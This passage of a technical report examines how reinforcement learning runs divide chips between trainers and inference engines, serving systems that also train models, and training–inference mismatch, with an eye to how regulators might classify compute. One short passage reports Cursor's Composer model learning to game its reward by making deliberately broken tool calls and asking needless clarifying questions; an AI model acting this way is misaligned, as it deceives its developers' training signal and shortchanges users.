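The Kimi K2 test measured only the transfer. In a separate demonstration, the developers trained a model with 32 billion weights while four copies of it generated rollouts. They shut down an inference engine at update 20 and again at update 40. Training continued with the remaining engines, and each restored engine received the latest weights at the next update. Servers can leave and rejoin a run in progress, so a list of its machines from the first day may soon be out of date.

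### Dynamo, a serving layer for outside trainers

Large services use another layer of software above the inference engines to distribute requests among them. NVIDIA's Dynamo does this for vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, and is used mainly for ordinary production inference.

Dynamo can also generate rollouts for a trainer that runs elsewhere. According to NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning*, Dynamo chooses an engine for each request, replaces engines that fail and provides controls for updating weights, while the RL framework trains the model, calculates rewards and decides whether a rollout is fresh enough to use.

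In the vLLM procedure in NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide*, the orchestrator gets a list of the engines and their addresses from Dynamo. It sends prompts through the same interface that ordinary applications use to request text. When new weights are ready, it contacts each engine directly to pause it, load the weights from a file and resume generation. NVIDIA still classifies much of this as experimental.

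Cognition has nevertheless used Dynamo in production to train its SWE-1.7 model, running inference on several clusters. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), a conference talk announcement, says Cognition sends compressed weight updates between data centres. At a site that only generates rollouts, an inspector might find Dynamo and an inference engine but no trainer.

The choice of inference software also does not show whether a server is generating rollouts or handling customer traffic. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a library based on vLLM that serves customers, runs evaluations and generates rollouts. *ROSE* (2026) proposes borrowing GPUs from the cluster that serves users when a training run needs more rollouts, and notes that rollout and serving teams often develop a shared inference engine.

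Developers tune inference servers differently for reinforcement learning than for chat. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* explains that reinforcement learning needs the highest total output, whereas a chat service also has to answer each user quickly. But a company that processes documents overnight would also care more about total output than quick answers, and it could use the same engine.

### How many chips generate rollouts

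Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, provide unusually detailed figures on how runs divide their chips. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and trained large mixtures of experts on programming tasks with three open-source frameworks. All four set-ups used separate placement:

| Model and framework | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Generators' share | Time the trainer spent waiting |
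|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, prime-rl | 64 | 192 | 75% | 30% |
| GLM-5, prime-rl | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, verl | 32, later 48 | 24 | 43%, later 33% | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, slime | 32 | 64 | 67% | 60% |

Generation delayed the trainer in every case, but for different reasons. In the GLM-5 run, the tasks were too easy. All 16 rollouts succeeded on an average of 55% of the problems, so those problems provided no training signal. In the verl run, answers grew longer as training went on, and the slowest answer in one batch took about two hours.

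The first run had a staleness limit of 16 updates and used 512 rollouts per update, 16 for each of 32 problems. Answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long and varied greatly in length. To avoid waiting for the slowest ones, the system started more rollouts than it needed and cancelled the rest once it had enough. It discarded 60% of all the rollouts it started. Even with three times as many chips as the trainer, the generators delivered only 1.95 usable rollouts per second, while the trainer could process 2.75.

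Baronio and colleagues give a simple rule for dividing the chips, which is to make both stages take the same time. Suppose a trainer GPU processes *s*<sub>train</sub> tokens per second and an inference GPU writes *s*<sub>roll</sub>. Let *r* be the number of new input tokens, such as prompts and tool results, for each token the model writes. The trainer has to process both, so the stages balance when

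inference GPUs / trainer GPUs = *s*<sub>train</sub> / (*s*<sub>roll</sub> × (1 + *r*))

If training processes 6,000 tokens per second, generation produces 1,000 and *r* = 1, the ratio is 3, so 75% of the chips are used for inference. Longer tool results or a faster inference engine would lower the ratio.

Inference accordingly takes up most of the chips in some published runs but not in others. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) used 24 of its 32 GPUs for inference, the same 75%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger run, on about 10,500 GB300 GPUs, with 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every trainer GPU, so inference took up 80–84% of the chips. By contrast, *SCALECUA* (2026) reports a share of only 25%, and *Maco-RL* (2026) used 32 to 40 chips for inference and 64 for training.

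### Chips and operations give different shares

Generators made up 192 of the 256 chips (75%) in the first SemiAnalysis run, but they probably did a much smaller share of the arithmetic. Excluding discarded rollouts, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, as in the basic loop, because it takes 2*N* operations per token and training takes 6*N*.

But discarded rollouts do cost something. Since the system kept 40% of the rollouts, it started 2.5 for each one it kept. If the discarded ones were as long as the others, generation took 2.5 × 2*N* = 5*N* operations for each token that reached the trainer:

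| Operations per token used in training | Discarded rollouts cost nothing | Discarded rollouts as long as kept ones |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2*N* | 5*N* |
| Training | 6*N* | 6*N* |
| Generation's share | 25% | 45% |

The true figure may lie outside the range between the two. Cancelled rollouts were cut short, but the system cancelled the slowest ones, which may already have been longer than a typical finished answer. Generation would reach half of the operations only if cancelled rollouts were on average a third longer than finished ones.

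The calculation also assumes that the trainer uses every rollout it receives exactly once, and it leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. If the trainer recomputed its activations to save memory, training would take 8*N* operations per token, and generation's share would fall to 20% in the first case and 38% in the second. The generators used 8-bit numbers and the trainer used 16-bit ones. The table counts both kinds of operation equally, although 8-bit operations take less hardware time.

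Even with these uncertainties, the trainers' share of operations was larger than their share of chips. The figures in the table imply that each trainer chip performed between 3.6 and 9 times as many operations as each generator chip. Generators lose time waiting for data from memory, and agents also pause while their tools run. Piché and colleagues assume that generation typically uses about a tenth of a GPU's arithmetic capacity. The trainer in the SemiAnalysis run used only 10.5%, so its generators probably used just a few per cent. A rule that counts chips would therefore classify the run as mostly inference, while one that counts operations would probably classify it as mostly training.

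### What remains of Premise 3

Premise 3 was that what a job itself does determines the category a rule assigns to it. The 192 generators only ran inference, like the imagined server that answers arithmetic questions for a training job, yet they made up three quarters of the chips in a training run. A list of their libraries would not show where their output went or where their next weights came from.

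Libraries are a more reliable sign of the kind of job if "job" means the whole training run. An honest declaration would then include the trainer, whose software is easy to recognize. This is enough for a rule that depends only on whether any training is taking place. Applying a rule that depends on the size of the run also requires knowing which servers belong to it and whether their work counts, which is a legal question. It is especially hard to tell which servers belong to the run if they are in another data centre or serve customers for part of the day.

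Inference during reinforcement learning can use more chip time than pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training a model. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, pretraining took 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 GPU-days. The reinforcement learning run lasted about four weeks, or roughly 294,000 GPU-days if all its chips were in use throughout. At the reported ratios, at least 234,000 of these went to inference. An inspector who counted only the machines with training software would have found all of the chip time used for pretraining but at most about a fifth of that used for reinforcement learning.

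## Serving systems that also train

Training runs now use inference engines, and some services that answer users also train models. Four practices are easy to confuse. An operator can load a finished adapter, a small set of added weights, into a running server. It can fine-tune an adapter on the same chips it uses to serve users. It can train a draft model, a small model that speeds up generation, on live traffic. Or it can keep updating the main model from users' reactions.

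| Practice | What changes | Where the gradients are computed | Software on the serving machines | How often weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading an adapter | The adapter in use | Elsewhere, beforehand | Inference engine | Whenever the operator loads one |
| Fine-tuning on serving chips | An adapter | On the serving chips | Inference engine with added training code | After every small batch of examples |
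| Training a draft model | The draft model | Usually on separate chips | Inference engine, often with code that records training data | From every few tokens to every thousand or so requests |
| Updating from users' reactions | All the main model's weights | In a trainer that receives data from the service | Inference engine | Every few hours |

### Loading a finished adapter

The best-known kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model behaves as if its weights were *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*.

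A server with a single adapter can add *BA* to *W* in advance. With several adapters this is impossible, as *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) explains, and the server has to compute each adapter's contribution separately. Requests that use different adapters can still share the much larger computation with *W*. Modern serving systems already support this, according to *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026).

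vLLM can load adapters at start-up or while it is running. For the second option, the operator sets the variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to `True` and then sends the server a loading command. In NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the same feature in Dynamo can fetch an adapter from a local file, cloud storage or Hugging Face without restarting anything.

After a server loads an adapter, its next answer may come from what is in effect a different model, such as one specialized in database queries. Loading an adapter is not training, however, because the server runs no backward pass or optimizer step. It installs the result of training that happened elsewhere, perhaps months earlier, much as a weight transfer does during reinforcement learning. The list of libraries does not change. The launch setting shows that the operator can change adapters, but not whether the operator has done so.

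The ability to load LoRA adapters at runtime is widespread. AIBrix, a tool that manages vLLM on clusters, depends on it for the feature described in its documentation page *Lora Dynamic Loading*. But vLLM's developers warn that runtime loading is a security risk and advise against using it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. It is not known how many live services use it.

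### Fine-tuning on the chips that answer users

Companies usually buy enough chips for their busiest moments, which leaves some idle the rest of the time. Chen and colleagues report that a coding assistant run by Nutanix, a cloud software company, had an average load of about 60% of capacity. Fine-tuning can use the idle chips because no user is waiting for it.

LoRA suits systems that both serve and train a model, since users' requests and fine-tuning can share one copy of the frozen main weights. The forward pass in fine-tuning is the same computation as prefill, the stage in which an inference engine reads a prompt, except that the trainer must keep some intermediate results for the backward pass. Freezing the main weights also halves the computation in the backward pass, because the trainer can skip their gradients. Ignoring the adapter, training a model with *N* parameters then takes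 about 4*N* operations per token instead of 6*N*.

Oliaro, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *FlexLLM*, combine the two jobs token by token. In each step, the scheduler first admits *c* tokens from users. It then adds the largest number of fine-tuning tokens, *s*, for which the predicted time *f*(*c*, *s*) stays within the latency limit. The researchers compared this with dividing the same A100 GPUs into two groups, three quarters for vLLM and one quarter for LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning library. Oliaro and colleagues measured these fine-tuning speeds, in tokens per second:

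| Model | FlexLLM, 4 user requests per second | FlexLLM, 20 requests per second | Separate GPUs, 20 requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9,400 | 7,200 | 3,800 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 3,700 | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 3,200 | 2,200 | 500 |

Both set-ups served users about equally well. The paper claims that fine-tuning keeps more than 76% of its peak speed when demand is highest. In the table, fine-tuning keeps 77% of its light-load speed with the smallest model but only 59% and 69% with the other two, so the claim seems to describe the smallest model.

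The amount of training is small. At 7,200 tokens per second and four operations per weight for each token, the four GPUs that ran the 8-billion-weight model would do about 2 × 10^19 training operations a day. They would need around 500 days to reach 10^22 operations, the threshold at which supervision would begin under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

FlexLLM is a serving system of its own. DeltaServe adds fine-tuning to an existing engine, as follows:

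1. The scheduler slips a training example into a batch of users' requests, in the form of a prompt that needs no answer.
2. The engine runs the whole batch. Small additions to its code save the intermediate results for the training example.
3. A second process on the same GPU, which can read the engine's memory, computes the gradients and changes the adapter.
4. If a new prompt arrives, the second process pauses at the next layer of the model and lets the engine go first.

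Each update uses about 256 tokens. Users' answers stay the same meanwhile, because only the training examples use the adapter in question.

The vLLM version of DeltaServe consists of about 4,000 lines of code and small changes to a dozen of the engine's files. In a test on four A100s with the Nutanix traffic, it fine-tuned about 40% faster than a conventional set-up in which three GPUs ran vLLM and one ran the training library torchtune. All requests met their latency limits. An inspector would have found torchtune on the fourth GPU of the conventional set-up, but with DeltaServe the main clue would be an unfamiliar module inside a copy of vLLM.

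*Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (Balmau, Banka and colleagues, 2026) presents BubbleTea, which derives the training code from the served model. It works with mixture-of-experts models, whose sub-networks sit on different GPUs. A GPU that receives few tokens finishes early and waits for the busiest one. Even after load balancing, these waits take up 8–13% of prefill time. BubbleTea predicts the length of each wait from the number of tokens going to each GPU and fills that time with very short pieces of fine-tuning.

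vLLM's fast routines cannot train a model as they stand. They produce outputs but keep no intermediate results, and they have no matching backward pass. Loading a second, trainable copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B would take another 15 GB on each GPU. BubbleTea's compiler instead works out a backward pass for the model as vLLM serves it and runs this on the weights already in memory. On a recording of real traffic, it trained 14 times as fast as an ordinary trainer that shared the GPUs without coordination. It also kept the 90th-percentile wait for a first token within 3% of what users would have seen without any training.

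All three systems train, since they compute gradients and update an adapter. They also make it harder to classify each process as training or serving. DeltaServe and BubbleTea run the weight updates in a separate process, but in FlexLLM and DeltaServe a single forward pass can contain both a user's prompt and a training example, so it is both inference and the first half of a training step.

Serving systems that also train are probably still rare. Oliaro and colleagues describe separate clusters for serving and fine-tuning as current practice, and Chen and colleagues call separate groups of GPUs a common approach in production. FlexLLM and DeltaServe are open source, but there is no public count of the services that use them.

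### Training a draft model on live traffic

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one forward pass. The check takes little longer than generating a single token, because the chip spends most of its time in both cases reading weights from memory.

The check is designed to preserve the main model's probabilities. Suppose the main model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the draft model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the main model's probability and *q* the draft model's. It always accepts B but accepts A only 62.5% of the time, so A's final probability is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. After a rejection, the software picks a token to which the draft model gave too low a probability. In this example that token is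 B, which brings B's final probability to 0.5 as well. A poor draft model therefore slows the service down but leaves its answers essentially unchanged.

How much time the method saves depends on how often the two models agree. If the main model accepts each proposed token with probability *α* and the draft model proposes *γ* tokens, one pass of the main model yields on average

(1 − *α*^(*γ*+1)) / (1 − *α*)

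tokens. With four proposals, raising *α* from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the yield from 2.3 tokens to 3.4. Agreement depends on what users ask, and this is the reason for training on live traffic. Park, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, found that a draft model trained on English made a service slower than no draft model at all when the requests were in other languages.

The TIDE system saves some of the main model's intermediate results while SGLang or vLLM answers users on H100 GPUs. A trainer on separate AMD GPUs uses these results to update the draft model with PyTorch's FSDP. TIDE deploys the new version only if the main model accepts more of its proposals. The trainer never loads the main model, and the draft model has only a single layer and an output stage. An inspector who found the trainer could easily conclude that the provider was training its main model, so the size of the model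 in training would be a better clue than the name FSDP.

*When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes Aurora, a system developed at Together AI that has a similar division. In one test, four H200 GPUs served a model with 229 billion weights and a fifth GPU trained its draft model. The researchers also tried updating at intervals of 48 to 1,600 requests. Throughput was best with an update every 80 requests, and more frequent updates disrupted the service too much.

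In simulated traffic of 40,000 prompts, Aurora started with an untrained draft model. When the topics were mixed, the main model eventually accepted 3.08 tokens per pass, compared with 2.63 from a draft model that was trained in advance and then kept fixed. When the topics came one after another, Aurora did slightly worse than the fixed model, with 2.46 tokens per pass compared with 2.57. Live training can therefore replace advance training, but it does not always give better results.

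Some systems train while they are writing an answer. *Test-Time Speculation* (Kumar, Sanghavi and Das, 2026) does this with the draft model during a single long answer. After each check, or every few checks, the software takes one gradient step that moves the draft model's probabilities towards the main model's. This increased the number of accepted tokens per pass by 41% on average. The algorithm starts each answer with the original draft model, so the updates don't last beyond that answer.

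Such frequent training has to use little compute. In *SpecBlock* (2026), one backward pass through the draft model takes about as much compute as a forward pass through the main model. The system therefore decides for each request whether to skip training, update only the output stage or update the whole draft model.

All of this is training under the definition used here, but it changes the draft model, not the main model whose abilities would worry a regulator. *Draft, Verify, and Improve* (Bhansali and Heck, 2025) makes the separation between the two less clear. It uses part of the main model as the draft model and updates an output stage attached to that part during generation. The part that checks the proposals stays fixed, so the answers still follow the original model. A rule that covered any change to a deployed model's weights would apply to this system, although users would notice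 only a change in speed.

Training a draft model also doesn't prove that a job serves users. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes training one during a reinforcement learning run, where the main model changes constantly and a fixed draft model would soon be out of date.

Together AI's commercial service includes draft models that learn from live traffic, called the *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* (2025). Wang and colleagues write, however, that most deployments train the draft model separately, before putting it into service. Park and colleagues add that major providers typically leave speculative decoding off by default.

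### Updating the deployed model itself

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses to it. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it if the results are good.

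A cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. The short cycle limits policy staleness because nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is about to update. For Tab, a smaller product that suggests edits as the user types, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025).

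Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they were measured with real users on a model that was in service at the time.

Mistakes in this kind of training also reach real users, whereas an error in draft-model training would only slow the service. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

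Cursor's updates are training, but the machines that answer users only do inference. The rollout servers in an ordinary reinforcement learning run generate text for the trainer, whereas Cursor's servers generate answers for customers. Those answers also become rollouts if Cursor later trains on them.

RLinf, a project that develops reinforcement learning software, described Tab in October 2025 as the first successful use of this method in a production service. Cursor has since extended the method to Composer. It is unknown how many other companies update their models this way. Users can see that a model's behaviour has changed, but they can't tell whether their own reactions caused the change.

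### Training through someone else's servers

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets customers train models without a trainer or an inference engine on their own machines. According to the company, the customer writes a simple Python script that runs on an ordinary CPU, and the service does the heavy computation on its GPUs. In Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, `forward_backward` computes gradients and `optim_step` updates the weights with Adam. Another command makes the updated model available for generating text. These commands are enough for a reinforcement learning loop.

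The basic example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* imports a single library, `tinker`. According to the documentation of retrain, an open-source training tool, retrain ignores its own settings for GPUs and inference engines when a user chooses Tinker. Only the dataset and the tokenizer load locally.

The customer's computer sends instructions to machines that do training and inference, but by the definitions it does neither itself. An accurate inventory of its software would include no PyTorch trainer and no vLLM, although the name `tinker` would be a useful hint to anyone who recognized it. The name would not show who owned the GPUs, because the server in Twinkle's *Tinker Client* accepts the same commands at an address the user chooses. The same script can therefore work with different providers or with the user's own machines.

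Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, offers a different way to divide the work. Its *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale* describes a setup in which the customer keeps the trainer and saves new weights to shared storage. Fireworks then loads the weights into its inference servers and generates the rollouts. This is separate placement across two companies, so neither company's inventory would show both halves of the run. Fireworks also offers a fully managed workflow.

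Cursor uses Fireworks for Composer 2. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says on the same page that the company runs more reinforcement learning when production traffic is low.

Oliaro and colleagues note that almost all companies that serve language models, including OpenAI, Google and Databricks, now sell fine-tuning as a service. The share of the world's training done this way is unknown. But a provider could find out how much training a given customer does through its service much more easily than someone inspecting the customer's computer could, because a service like Tinker receives every request for a gradient or an optimizer step as a separate command.

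## Why training and serving code are being made to agree

The trainer and the inference engine in a reinforcement learning run usually come from different projects, so each has its own implementation of the same model. Given the same weights and text, the two implementations compute slightly different probabilities. This training–inference mismatch can ruin a run, and some developers now try to remove it by having the two programs share code.

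### How small errors add up

Reinforcement learning assumes that the model in training wrote the rollouts itself. The importance ratio shows how well this holds for a single token:

*r* = *p* / *q*

Here *q* is the probability the engine recorded when it picked the token, and *p* is the probability the trainer computes for it. The correction for policy staleness uses a ratio of the same form, but in this case the weights are identical and only the software differs.

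The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, which equals *e* raised to the sum of their differences in log-probability, log *p* − log *q*. Suppose the trainer's log-probability is 0.001 higher at every token. Each token's ratio is then only about 1.001, but over 10,000 tokens the differences add up to 10, and the response's ratio is *e*^10, or about 22,000. Independent differences of the same size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would partly cancel. Their sum would typically be about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, which keeps the ratio within about 10% of 1.

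Real errors are partly systematic. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 16-bit vLLM engine with a trainer in verl. The engine's log-probabilities for the tokens it picked were on average 0.0008 higher than the trainer's. The true average cannot be negative, because the engine is more likely to pick a token when its error raises that token's probability. Over 10,000 tokens the differences add up to about 8, so the trainer would typically assign a response a probability about 3,000 times lower than the engine did.

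### Why reinforcement learning is so sensitive

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, works well even when the answers come from a completely different model. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) explain in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* why reinforcement learning tolerates much less difference between the model that generates the text and the model being trained.

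Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and the next token is either A or B. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.50, but a small error in the engine raises A's to 0.51. The engine picks A slightly more often than the trainer's probabilities imply. Because every pick earns a reward, the updates push the trainer towards 0.51. When the engine receives the new weights, the same error raises A's probability to 0.52, and it keeps rising with further updates.

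Marek and Ryabinin call this "drift". GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which reduces drift but does not eliminate it. The expected advantage is positive halfway through a promising answer and negative after a mistake, so the errors still push the weights in one direction or the other.

The errors come mostly from rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing in between, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Ordinary 16-bit formats have the same problem on a much smaller scale.

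A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. It splits long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the number of requests in the batch or on whether the model is generating one token or processing thousands. Different splits can give slightly different results. Mixtures of experts magnify these differences, because even a tiny one can send a token to another expert. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found only small differences in an ordinary model but occasional very large ones in a mixture of experts.

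### VeXact, a test with the mismatch removed

A run can fail for many reasons, including a bad reward or poor settings. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a study led by ByteDance, isolates the mismatch. The researchers wrote VeXact, a small inference engine for verl that uses the same model code and kernels as the FSDP trainer. Its probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. They then trained models with VeXact and with vLLM, with the rest of the set-up unchanged.

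| Model and algorithm | Training reward with vLLM | Training reward with VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Rose to 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, old probabilities from the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero around step 1,665 | About 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, old probabilities from the engine | Fell to about 0.4 | About 0.93 |

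REINFORCE, an older algorithm, makes a single update from each batch of rollouts. In the GRPO runs, the trainer made several updates per batch and limited them by comparing each token's current probability with its probability before the first update. Both of the software's methods for getting this earlier probability failed.

If the trainer recomputes a token's old probability, the result differs from the one the engine used to generate the token. Using the engine's recorded value avoids that error, but the trainer still calculates the update with its own arithmetic, so the update may not have the intended effect in the engine. In the first ten steps of another run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when VeXact was used.

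The failure was also hard to notice. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the usual measures of how far the model had moved looked normal for 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

The VeXact study is strong evidence that mismatch alone can destroy a run. The pattern held across three random seeds and for a small Llama model. However, nearly all the tests used mathematics problems, and the largest model had 30 billion parameters.

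Mismatch does not always cause a collapse. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model of the same size for 800 steps without any correction, even though their engine used mildly reduced precision. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' tests, two reinforcement learning methods broke down when the mismatch was about 12 and 60 times that of an ordinary engine.

Fireworks' *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* describes a faster failure with GLM-5.2, a large mixture-of-experts model. The mismatch was 0.013 per token, about 16 times what Yu, Wang and colleagues measured for ordinary vLLM. The reward fell from about 0.9 to below 0.2 around step 20, while an otherwise identical run without mismatch did not collapse. Fireworks sells the matched system and reports only one task, so this is weaker evidence than the VeXact study.

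### Correcting the error statistically

The easiest remedy leaves both programs as they are and weights each token by its importance ratio, as in the correction for staleness. But if the engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.1, the ratio is 100, and that token can dominate the update. For one mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the upper bound on the noise was more than 20 times as high with the exact ratio as with no correction.

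*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* therefore proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps the ratio. With a cap of 2, the token in the example would count twice instead of 100 times. The cap reduces the noise but leaves some of the original error uncorrected. In the VeXact study, the best correction combined such a cap with a rule that discarded responses whose total mismatch was too large, and its results came close to VeXact's. However, it also discarded some useful rollouts, and its thresholds are hard to set without an exact run for comparison.

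Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which calculates the average change that the engine's errors would make to the weights at each token and subtracts it, without using the ratio. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) compared the two methods on a small Qwen3 model that learned to solve number puzzles. One engine used 8-bit numbers, and another used 16-bit numbers but kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps.

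| Correction | Test accuracy, 8-bit engine | Test accuracy, stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with neither rounding errors nor stale weights gave 46.5%. The test had only 64 problems, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but the corrections clearly worked much better for rounding errors than for stale weights. Li, Zhou and Lan explain that the rounding error stays about the same during training, while the effect of staleness grows with every update.

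A developer who is satisfied with these corrections has little reason to share code between the trainer and the engine.

### Matching the arithmetic

Another approach is to reduce the rounding errors themselves. Trainers and engines often use BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of numbers but rounds them coarsely. FP16 has a narrower range but rounds eight times as finely. According to Marek and Ryabinin, switching both programs to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

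Eliminating the mismatch requires kernels that always add numbers in the same order. A batch-invariant kernel splits its sums the same way for any batch size, so other users' requests cannot change an answer. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers combined such kernels with TorchTitan, a PyTorch trainer. They compared every kernel in the forward pass, imported vLLM's versions into the trainer and wrote backward passes for them. The mismatch fell to exactly zero for a model with 1.7 billion weights, which learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward, although the run was 2.4 times slower.

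Batch invariance does not help if the trainer and the engine divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by adding numbers in a fixed tree order, which gives the same result on one GPU as on four. A model trained this way solved 73% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 60% after ordinary BF16 training.

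Making the two programs agree now slows training less than it did. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, matched vLLM to Megatron for a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights on eight H100s, and each training step took 25% longer. Both programs follow a written specification of every choice that can affect rounding, and the software compares digital fingerprints of the specification to check that they match. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward, but the test lasted only 50 steps, whereas the large model's reward in the VeXact study started to fall only after step 280.

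### RLAX, one library for both jobs

Apple went further by using one library for both training and inference. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its reinforcement learning framework for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The trainer is AXLearn, an existing training library. The developers added continuous batching and a KV cache divided into blocks so that AXLearn could also serve as the inference engine, in place of vLLM or SGLang. The trainer and inference workers are separate parts of the system, but both run AXLearn.

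The probabilities still differed, for two reasons. First, the inference workers split each weight matrix across several chips to answer quickly, while the trainer divided the work in other ways, so the two added numbers in different orders. Second, AXLearn's compiler produced different code for the two jobs. It could merge neighbouring operations to save time in inference, but it couldn't make some of these merges in training because the forward pass had to save intermediate results for the backward pass.

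Zhou and colleagues made the trainer discard most intermediate results and recompute them later, so that its forward pass compiled more like the inference version. They also recomputed the probabilities of the rollouts with a copy of the old model, divided among the chips as in training. The two changes reduced the 95th percentile of the average log-probability difference per step from 0.044 to 0.020 for a model with 32 billion weights. They slowed the whole run by less than 10%.

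Sharing a library is neither sufficient nor necessary for training and serving code to compute equal probabilities. RLAX uses one library and still has a mismatch, while the experiment with vLLM and TorchTitan used two libraries and had no mismatch.

### What keeps the engines apart

Low-precision generation is probably the strongest reason to keep some mismatch. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones lets a GPU hold more rollouts at once. Marek and Ryabinin consider removing the mismatch completely impractical because it would make generation much less efficient.

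Some methods can tolerate a large mismatch. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own responses and a fixed teacher model scores every token. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights this way at more than 200 times the mismatch of an ordinary engine and found no loss of quality. Training failed at about twice that level. Generating in 8-bit let the engine hold at least 1.93 times as many tokens in its KV cache. Together, 8-bit and asynchronous generation let the model reach the same quality 1.62 times faster.

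The choice of what to store in 8 bits matters, though. For that model, an engine was safe only if it kept the first layer's part of the KV cache in 16 bits. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs, similarly warns that an 8-bit KV cache is unsafe for reinforcement learning. Verma recommends 8-bit weights and activations instead, and reports that AWQ, a method of compressing weights, made a mixture-of-experts model send tokens to different experts during rollouts. If outputs change after a speed-up, Verma advises first checking how far the probabilities have moved from those of a 16-bit engine and whether tokens are going to different experts.

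Training and generation may also need different algorithms. Some recent models, including the one that Jiang tested, contain Gated DeltaNet layers, which summarize earlier text in a running state. Trainers process the text in chunks to work in parallel, while engines update the state one token at a time. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently. Jiang measured how much slower a layer becomes if both programs use the same method:

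| Method used by both programs | Training | Reading a prompt | Writing a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | No change | No change | 36.6 times slower |
| One token at a time | 4.42 times slower | 4.31 times slower | No change |
| Jiang's combination of the two | 1.43 times slower | 1.67 times slower | 1.38 times slower |

The compromise makes exact matching affordable, but each job still runs more slowly than with its own method.

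The trainer and the engine also lay out the weights differently because their memory needs differ. Hao and colleagues explain that vLLM merges some of the matrices it receives.

Developers also have to redo exact matching for every new model and type of GPU, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues. In an asynchronous run, stale weights cause error even when the code is identical, so developers may still need a statistical correction.

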